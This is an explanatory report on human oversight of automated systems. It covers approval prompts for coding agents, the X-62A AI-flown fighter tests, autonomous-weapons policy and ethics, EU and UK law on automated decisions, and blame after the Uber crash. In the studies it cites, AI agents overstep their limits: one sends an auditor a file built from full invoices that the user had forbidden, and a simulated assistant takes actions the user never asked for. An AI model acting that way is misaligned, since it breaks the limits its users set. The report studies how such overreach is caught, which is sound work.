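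The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. Much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from people's own reports. People adapted to search engines but may not adapt to agents in the same way, because a search engine only returns results for them to evaluate, while an agent takes actions they have to authorise. Better explanations may not solve the problem either, because people need attention and skill to judge an explanation, and long use may erode both.

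A third objection is that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences can't be relied on to fix the problem if tired people supply the preferences. They accept automated checks as a supplement to human review, but Anthropic's data support replacing routine human approval with an automated check, at least for commands that are plainly dangerous.

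### Better information for the reviewer

People might do better if prompts told them what a command would do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out temporary files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can recreate, but in another it deletes the source code. The effect depends on a file inside the project, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from the command alone.

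A system called Caper first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records what changes. A language model then compares these changes with the user's request and either keeps or discards them. On one set of tests, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks, compared with 14.8–21.2% for six existing systems. Caper can't undo an email or a payment, so it disconnects the copy from outside networks. The study didn't test whether people would use the same record as well as the model does.

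Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, did test people. In one of their scenarios, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send a file to the auditor, which seems fine, but it built the file from the full invoices several steps earlier. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules, using one of four displays:

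| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, user's rules and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The evidence in these displays came from a separate recorder, not the agent's own account. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The summary may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but after adjustment its effect ranged from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more, so it could be due to chance.

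Better displays still take too much time and lead people to refuse too many legitimate requests to be used for everything. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe. If people behaved as they did in the study, replacing the short description with the best display would stop about 3 more unsafe requests, but people would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and spend an extra 4.7 hours on review. If half of the requests were unsafe, as in the study, the same display would stop about 154 more unsafe requests, and people would refuse only 29 more legitimate ones. Detailed review therefore makes sense for a small number of requests that another check has already flagged as risky.

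### Fewer requests, on the right things

Asking for approval less often doesn't help by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated check, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

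Standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who set them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until a prompt appeared. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, people approved 133 at the prompt, and their rules automatically allowed only 15.

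Yan's results also complicate the case for automated checks. The group that approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, slightly more than the group with the automated check. The people approving actions had only 18 decisions to make, about everyday matters such as purchases and messages, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted. Human review seems to work much better under those conditions than in a long coding session.

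The case for human review is clearest when an action is irreversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a human reviewer who refused a harmful software change that an agent proposed during testing in July 2026.

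Plans are the other good candidate. A plan arrives once, before the agent has done anything, and describes the task in terms the user can compare with what she wanted. Accepting or rejecting the whole plan also avoids the problem in the five-state example, where a doctor accepted one step of a plan and refused the next. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, although it doesn't show that they reject the bad ones. Rates also vary between products. *Waypoint* (2026) reports that engineers using HULA, another coding system, approved 82% of its plans, but adds that approval alone doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed them.

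A plan can also be falsely reassuring. Some developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) assumed the plan accurately described what the agent had done, and checked it instead of the code. They may not notice if the agent departs from the plan. Reading a full record of the agent's steps doesn't easily solve this, because participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but important errors in long lists of steps.

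An automated check could do that part of the job. The approved plan would state which files, jobs and systems the agent may change, much like the sentences that Yang and colleagues added to their requests, and the check would enforce those limits. The person would make the final call on the plan, any departure from it and any irreversible step. She would still need to notice if the plan named the wrong files, but she would read it at the start of the task instead of after 50 other prompts.

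## Fighter aircraft and weapons: speed and moral responsibility

A programmer can usually stop a coding agent a minute after approving its plan and lose little, but in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, a second can be too late. The US military has let learned agents fly a fighter in mock dogfights, with pilots aboard who could take back control but could not have approved each turn. Unlike cooling plants and code, weapons also raise the moral question of whether a person should make the decision to kill even if a machine would decide better.

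### The X-62A test programme

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 fighter modified so that software can fly it. The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates it at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The school and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it in a programme called Air Combat Evolution to find out whether pilots could trust software in a dogfight.

The agents learned by reward. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, they taught themselves in "billions" of simulations instead of studying reports of human fights. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, describes in *Autonomy for the World* a league in which the best agents faced increasingly strong opponents. Its agents had to win more than 90% of their attacking matches and lose fewer than 10% of their defensive ones.

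Early agents won all five of their simulated fights against human pilots. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) explains that nobody had yet trained them to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft, so their record is a poor guide to a real fight. Engineers added the rules before the agents flew, and pilots found more problems in flight. The pilots thought one agent closed in too aggressively before firing its gun, so Shield AI's engineers built the pilots' rule of thumb for closing speed into its training.

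The official account, Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), reports a total of 21 test flights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) dates them from December 2022 to September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 flights before the dogfights began, which is inconsistent with the official total. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* records 12 flights in December 2022 alone, but a second research programme shared those flights.

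In September 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks flying against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, and officials declined to say who won. The X-62A flew defensively at first, then attacked, and finally met the F-16 nose to nose. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

The X-62A carried safety pilots who could disengage the agent at any time. Kohler reports that they never used the safety switch during the dogfights, and Defense News reports that they never had to take over the flying. This is encouraging, but with only 21 flights, the true takeover rate could plausibly be as high as 13% of flights. The team also kept changing the software, so the flights didn't all test the same agent.

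The flights also don't show that a pilot could have stopped a bad turn in time. If the aircraft approached each other at 1,200 miles per hour, the distance between them shrank by 1,760 feet every second. Shield AI mentions a rule that aircraft must stay at least 1,000 feet apart. An agent 2,000 feet away that turned straight towards the other aircraft would have broken that rule in less than 0.6 seconds. A pilot who took 0.3 seconds to react would have had less than 0.3 seconds left to change the aircraft's course.

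### What the pilots controlled

So the pilots had to exercise their authority mostly through decisions they could make before the dangerous second. In later flights on the same aircraft in 2025, for example, students at the school tested agents that dodge simulated missiles. According to Aerospace America's account of the half-dozen flights, the crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario, and pressed "go" on a tablet. They took back the controls once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit, or gone outside the safety limits.

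| Decision | Who or what makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent flies, and in what scenario | The crew | Before each run |
| Which heights, distances and loads are too risky | The test team | Before the flight |
| How to turn, climb and dive | The agent | Moment by moment |
| Whether to stop the run | The crew | At any time |

DARPA's *ACE*, the agency's description of the dogfighting programme, describes a similar division of work in a real battle. A person may set the strategy and choose the targets and weapons, while the system handles the manoeuvres. The person still makes the final call on the mission, but not on each manoeuvre.

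This division lets an agent do things that a pilot would have refused. On one missile flight, the agent went left by banking right and pushing, where a human pilot would have banked left and pulled. The maneuver lifted the crew out of their seats and made one of them extremely nauseous. Nobody had to decide in the moment whether it was brilliant or stupid, because the missile was simulated, the aircraft had room to recover, and the crew could look at the result afterwards. AlphaGo's commentators had no comparable way to test move 37 before judging it.

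Software can also enforce the limits, even against a human pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) tested a method called control barrier functions on the X-62A. In its simplest form, the method lets an aircraft lose only a fixed share of its remaining safety margin each second. If the floor is 10,000 feet and the share is 10%, the aircraft can descend at up to 200 feet per second at 12,000 feet, up to 50 at 10,500, and not at all at the floor. The version on the X-62A blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. It completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits.

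Ordinary F-16s already carry a collision avoidance system that takes control if the aircraft is about to crash and the pilot isn't steering clear. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits it with saving several lives. The pilot can overrule an agent that flies badly, but it is safer to let the software take control in the last second before a crash.

The programme has since moved towards equipment that could be used in combat. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the AI-piloted aircraft on 2 May 2024, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. In April 2026, agents on the X-62A began using live infrared data to intercept a real aircraft, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. In these tests, an intercept meant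 flying into a tactical position, not shooting. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a switch that lets the pilot change between human and AI control.

Both aircraft still have somebody in the cockpit. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) quoted the school's commandant as saying that there was no way to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning. But DARPA eventually wants pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft. These have no switch within a pilot's reach. Taking back control will depend on a radio link that an enemy may jam, so the limits that people set before take-off will matter even more.

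### What US policy requires

The X-62A flights involved no decisions about whether to kill anyone. The main US policy on weapons that might make such decisions is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated. Both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

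The Department of Defense also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software. According to its summary, a weapon must have performed well under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Proposals for autonomous weapons go through a senior review unless they qualify for an exemption.

None of this requires a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop." CNAS (2023) noted that the revision kept the phrase about human judgment unchanged. The official in charge of the revision told Breaking Defense that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

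The department has never clearly defined the word "appropriate". An operator who approves every shot would meet the standard, but a commander who picks the area, the hours and the type of target and never sees an individual target plausibly would too. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing the chance to clarify the term.

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the department to update the Directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the department doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 wording seems to stand. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes one of the memorandum's aims, which is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned that a rushed update could shorten testing and weaken human judgment. The Pentagon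 is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on the timetable.

Congress may settle part of the question by law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of such rules, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or shut it down, and switch to manual control. The military would have to record how the weapon selected its targets. The draft would forbid AI to decide on the launch of a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, it would require a way to stop an attack but not a person's approval beforehand, so it resembles the safety switch on the X-62A more than a final call on each shot.

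### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to set a stricter limit by agreement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, discusses the company's February 2026 dispute with the government over military use of its language model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

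The courts have split on this. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

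The litigation concerns what the government may do to a supplier, so it does not settle whether a weapon may kill without a person's approval. It does raise the question of who should set a weapon's limits. A developer may understand better than any commander where its model fails. But if only the developer can change a limit, a commander who finds in the field that the limit is wrong cannot lift it.

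### Must a person decide to kill?

The moral argument against letting a machine decide to kill has four steps:

1. Deliberately killing someone is permissible only if somebody has judged that there is good enough reason to do it.
2. To make that judgment, one has to understand what it means to take a life, and be able to hold back because of it.
3. A machine has no such understanding. A learned policy picks the action with the highest expected reward, and a death is one more quantity in the total.
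4. So if a machine makes the decision, nobody has made the judgment, and the killing is wrong however accurate the machine is.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said in 2026 that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm," as quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The requirement to judge each person before attacking is harder to defend than it looks, because artillery crews fire at positions without judging each person inside them. Someone who accepts the requirement must either condemn a good deal of ordinary warfare or allow a judgment about a place or a group to count. If such a judgment counts, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon after tanks in an empty valley for an hour may have judged enough. A commander who sends the same weapon into a city for a week has not, because he can't foresee whom it will encounter. The disagreement is then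 more about how much the person who launches the weapon can know in advance than about whether someone approves each target.

Frightened soldiers often fire without thinking about the value of a life, which is another possible objection to the third step. But a soldier could have thought about it, and others can blame her for failing to.

The most serious objection to the conclusion is that a machine may be more accurate. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks, human decisions would kill 50 civilians by mistake and a machine's would kill 30. Requiring a human decision would then kill 20 more civilians, who would not benefit from the fact that someone with a conscience made the error. A defender can answer that saving more lives does not justify some wrongs. This answer is already uncomfortable when 20 lives are at stake, and few people would give it if the number were 20,000. It seems easier to defend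 the more modest claim that the lack of human judgment is a real wrong, but one that saving enough lives could outweigh.

The modest version depends on evidence, and there is very little of it. The X-62A's record shows how well agents manoeuvre, but not how well they tell a soldier from a farmer. Evidence of that would also be hard to collect, because after an attack nobody may be able to establish who the dead were or what they would have done. Researchers faced the same problem with defendants whom judges had detained. A military that claims its weapon is more accurate than its soldiers would need a reliable count of both kinds of mistake.

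Kendall argued in 2023 that people are too slow for air combat. "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose," he said, in remarks that DefenseScoop reports. He argued that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act, while an AI needs a microsecond. The practical gap is smaller because the aircraft itself takes much longer than a microsecond to turn, but tenths of a second clearly matter in a dogfight. They matter for flying the aircraft and for shooting down an incoming missile, but the decision to attack a particular person doesn't necessarily have to be as fast. A commander can often make that decision minutes or hours before the manoeuvring starts, which is how DARPA divides the work. Where there really is no time, insisting on a person's decision makes losing more likely, but that doesn't make the moral argument for it mistaken.

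Others reply that existing law is enough. The law of war already obliges attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. Human Rights Watch considers human judgment essential for complying with it. That claim depends partly on what machines can do, so a good enough machine could weaken it. Such a machine would not weaken the four-step argument, which holds that an attack can be lawful and still wrong.

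### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners often ask that weapons remain under "meaningful human control." The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). On their account, having a person at the controls isn't enough for meaningful control, and a system can be under such control even when nobody is steering it. They set two conditions for it.

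The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If its commanders would hold fire when a school bus drives up, the weapon must do the same. The tracing condition requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who helped design or use it, understood what it could do, and knew that others could rightly hold them responsible for that behaviour.

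The X-62A meets both conditions fairly well. Its limits reflect what the pilots care about, and the agents changed when pilots objected to how they flew. The people who pressed "go" had watched the same agents in simulators and knew their weaknesses. They didn't predict the strange left turn, but tracing doesn't require them to predict every move as long as they understand what the system can do.

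A hypothetical weapon selects a vehicle, shows the operator a picture, and fires after five seconds unless she vetoes the attack. On paper she has a lot of power, because she can stop any attack.

Her veto improves tracking only if it makes the weapon respond to reasons that it would otherwise miss. It does if the picture shows a red cross on the roof and she reliably spots such things in five seconds. But if the software mistook an ambulance for an army truck because the picture was blurred, she has the same blurred picture. The software testers similarly struggled with the dangerous commands that the automatic check missed. She also has no time to radio anyone who might know more. The volunteers who judged an agent's requests, with no lives at stake, typically took more than three times as long as she has.

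She may not meet the tracing condition, because she may not know how the weapon picks its targets or when it tends to fail, and five seconds is too short to find out. The condition can still be met if someone else understood the weapon, such as a commander who had studied the test results and chose where to use it. If nobody did, her veto doesn't satisfy the condition, though she may well take the blame because she was nearest.

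If the weapon had to wait for the operator's approval, a slow or distracted operator would cause a missed attack instead of a wrong one. But when a missile is heading for a ship, the same wait could let it sink the ship. Whether the weapon should wait by default therefore depends on how much harm a delay would cause, and the case for waiting is much stronger for a weapon that attacks people.

With more time and better information, the operator's veto could meet both conditions. A weapon with no veto could also meet them if there were narrower limits on where it goes and what it attacks. So the two conditions won't satisfy everyone who accepts the four-step argument, because a weapon could respond to all the right reasons and be under a commander who understood it thoroughly, and still kill someone without any person having made a decision about them.

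## European law: required oversight and who is answerable

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions made without human involvement. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires that people be able to oversee the systems it classes as high-risk, but does not cover systems used only for military purposes. Neither law's requirements depend on whether a system learned by reward.

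In an invented example, a benefits office uses a reinforcement learning system to recommend the next step for each claim: pay it, ask for documents, arrange an interview or refuse it. A clerk makes the final call, and she approves 97% of the recommendations. A man whose claim she refused wants to know who made the decision.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

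In the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) partly closed a loophole that the word "solely" seems to create. An organisation could try to avoid the rule by letting a system do all the work and employing somebody to press a button at the end.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that uses statistical methods, not reinforcement learning, to score how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information to its clients, who made the decisions.

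If the court had accepted SCHUFA's claim that it had made no decision, nobody would have had to explain the refusal, because the lender had made the decision without having the explanation, which SCHUFA held.

The CJEU ruled that calculating the score was itself a decision, because the score played a "determining role" in whether a bank would lend. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

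The court didn't investigate how banks use scores. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the court relied on the German court's description, in which a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The judgment doesn't specify what percentage that is, or what would happen if bank staff studied each application and then agreed with the score.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

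The AI Act regulates the system more than the decision. It divides the work between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
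- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output. In Baum and Laux's terms, either a gate or a switch could comply, so the article does not create a general right to have a human make the final call.

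A safe state is also harder to find for some systems than for others. A cooling plant can go back to its old controller, but a benefits system that halts could leave thousands of people without rent money. The benefits office has to decide beforehand who would process their claims.

The clerk's system would be high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a collection of worked examples, includes a system that assesses claims for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. A tool that only summarises medical reports for the case handler is exempt from the high-risk rules because she must review the relevant information herself before deciding. If she trusts the summary without checking the reports, that reason no longer applies.

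Automation bias is the only bias the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias. They find the choice somewhat arbitrary, since people also reject good advice, and a provider worried about automation bias could display so many caveats that overseers start overruling correct recommendations.

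Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the deployer should share the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. The explicit duty falls on the provider, which controls the design and the instructions, but the deployer controls tiredness, workload and training, which also matter. A provider might do no more than put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this shouldn't be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The European Commission's *Article 26* supports sharing the duty to some extent, since it obliges deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

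When a remote biometric identification system finds a match, for example between a face on a street camera and one in a database, nobody may act on it until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% of false matches would get past both. The figure could be close to 20% if they look at the same blurred picture or if the second knows what the first concluded, so the benefit of a second check depends heavily on how independent their judgments are. There is a large exception for police, migration, border and asylum uses where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

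These duties are not yet in force. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

| Systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
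| High-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates | 2 August 2028 |

The clerk might wait even longer. Under Article 111, a system already in use before the rules apply is mostly exempt until its design changes significantly, but one meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to her office.

### The British test

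The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated in the UK if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated assessment of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

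Under this wording, the involvement of the person who presses the button counts only if it is meaningful. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the test is how much the score influenced the result. The two tests will usually agree, but they could differ for a clerk who reads every file carefully and nearly always reaches the system's conclusion. Her involvement is meaningful, but a low score still leads to a refusal in almost all cases.

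Britain also loosened the rules for solely automated decisions of this importance. The EU prohibits them unless an exception applies, while the UK now generally permits them, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The person affected must still receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

### Does the clerk decide?

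The clerk's 97% doesn't settle the question, any more than the same approval rate did for programmers using a coding agent.

It helps to count refusals separately. Suppose the system recommends paying 80 claims out of 100 and refusing 20, and the clerk overrides three recommendations. If all three were refusals, she followed 17 of 20 refusals, or 85%, and three people received money that the system would have denied them. If all three were payments, she followed all 20 refusals. The second pattern looks much more like the one in the SCHUFA case, although she followed 97 of the 100 recommendations in both.

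Even 20 out of 20 could be the result of careful work if the system is good. What matters is what she would have done if the recommendation had been different, and an office could test this. It could take 100 old files of people who were clearly entitled to the benefit, show "pay" on half of them at random and "refuse" on the other half, and have a clerk decide them all again. These are invented results for two clerks who both approve 97% of recommendations in their daily work:

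| | Paid when the screen showed "pay" | Paid when the screen showed "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk who checks | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Clerk who follows | 49 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

The recommendation changes the first clerk's decisions by 6 percentage points and the second's by 90. The first clerk is making the decisions herself, and the system she works with happens to be accurate. In the second clerk's case, the system plays the determining role in any ordinary sense of the phrase. The test is weaker if a clerk knows about it, because she will probably read more carefully. It also measures only her habits, so it can't show how she decided a particular person's claim.

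That last weakness is a problem in court because, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain, a single decision will rarely show that automation bias influenced it. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine a reviewer's working conditions and the time stamps on her decisions. If a file takes ten minutes to read and she approved the refusal after 40 seconds, it is hard to argue that she considered the file.

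It may also be unclear what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow, a hiring system's provider promises that women's chance of an interview will be at least 80% of men's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's chance is only 75% of the men's. The overseer has numerical evidence of unfairness, but the difference is one person, and European discrimination law has relied more on context than on such thresholds. If she lets the list stand, nobody can easily prove that she was biased towards the machine.

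In the SCHUFA case, one company made the score and another used it, and the court worried about a gap between them. The clerk and her system belong to the same office, so a court could treat her case differently. On Laux and Ruschemeier's broad reading of the judgment, the test is whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated one, even if a responsible person had the power to decide otherwise. An office could then comply fully with Article 14 and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. This seems the better reading, since the claimant is in the same position whether a bank or the office that runs the system makes the final decision.

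Because the system recommends a sequence of steps, a step before the refusal may decide the outcome. Suppose the clerk approves a request for six documents within ten days. The man is in hospital and doesn't reply, so the system correctly recommends refusing his incomplete claim. The clerk could review that recommendation perfectly and still refuse the claim. The CJEU refused to treat SCHUFA's score as mere preparation for somebody else's decision, and the same reasoning could apply to the request for documents if it determines the outcome for most people who receive it.

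If a court found that the clerk doesn't decide, the office might not have to stop using the system, because a benefits law could authorise automated decisions with suitable safeguards. The claimant would then have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to have a person reconsider his case. He is therefore worst off when the clerk is the decision-maker on paper but checks nothing, because he gets neither a real review nor the rights that come with an automated decision. Once the AI Act's rules apply, the office will at least have to tell him that it used a high-risk system, even if the system only assisted the clerk.

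### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that they shouldn't reassure anyone and made two objections.

The first objection is that people can't do what the policies ask of them. Most can't reliably tell a good recommendation from a bad one, and warnings, training and explanations haven't been shown to fix this. The bail judges' record supports the objection, but it is too strong as a general rule, because the intensive care doctors caught most of the unsafe doses and the Allegheny call screeners caught some of the faulty scores. People's ability to oversee a system depends on the task, so a law that covers benefits, credit, hiring and border control can't assume that they can do it.

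His second objection is that the rules make poor systems look legitimate. An agency that might hesitate to let an inaccurate system refuse benefits may be more willing to adopt it if a clerk approves each refusal. The agency can tell critics that a human makes the decision, and both the agency and the vendor can blame the clerk when something goes wrong. If the first objection is right, the public has accepted the system because of a safeguard that provides little protection.

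Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the system would need democratic approval before use.

A large agency could feasibly test this. Suppose clerks working alone wrongly refuse 10% of claims, and the agency hopes the system will reduce this to 8%. A trial with about 3,200 claims in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A national benefits office handles that many claims quickly, but a small town doesn't, so it would have to rely on evidence from elsewhere, where the clerks and claimants may differ.

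The proof can also go out of date. Clerks get used to a system over months, and the developers retrain it, so a trial at the start is weak evidence about the third year. The rule also keeps the agency's current practice in place until there is proof. If clerks working alone wrongly refuse many people, waiting prolongs that harm, though it is less visible than the harm from a new system.

The law currently requires less than Green calls for, and even compliance with that may be hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to set clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers understand a system's limits well enough.

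### What defenders can reply

A defender of oversight rules can concede most of Green's first objection and still want a person involved, partly because people need somebody to complain to. Reviewing a specific complaint is much easier than searching for errors in a stream of mostly correct recommendations. A clerk who would never have noticed a mistake among 150 claims a day can often see it at once when the claimant writes that the office has counted his late wife's income. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises debates about human oversight for concentrating on the professional who operates the system, when it matters at least as much whether the affected person can understand and question the decision.

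But this only helps people who complain. If the office wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and 100 of them appeal and win, the other 900 are still refused. Those who don't appeal may well be the ones who are ill or can't write a good letter.

Defenders also value having a named decision-maker. A claimant who is told "the system refused your claim" has nobody to question, whereas a named official has to give reasons and can be told to reconsider. This is a good reason to name someone, but not necessarily the clerk, who may have less control over the outcome than the manager who bought the system and set her workload.

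The power to stop the system is probably the strongest of the three replies, because it doesn't require anyone to spot the error in a single case. If refusals double in the week after an update, a supervisor with the weekly totals will notice, even though no clerk could see the change in a single file. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which examines many outputs together and can lead to retraining or redesign. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a serious enough risk must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

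All three replies are arguments for something other than routine approval. An office could let the system settle straightforward payments, give every refused claimant a proper human review on request, and put a manager in charge of stopping the system. Claimants could then contest refusals, a named person would be answerable, and the system could be stopped, without anyone having to approve 150 recommendations a day. Green's demand for evidence would apply to this arrangement too, and nothing in the replies justifies exempting it.

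### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when a highly automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs blame that could otherwise fall on the technology and the company behind it.

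The best-known candidate is a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had direct control, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation report in 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between these labels. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

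The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before any emergency response, to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The Volvo's own emergency braking couldn't activate because Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving.

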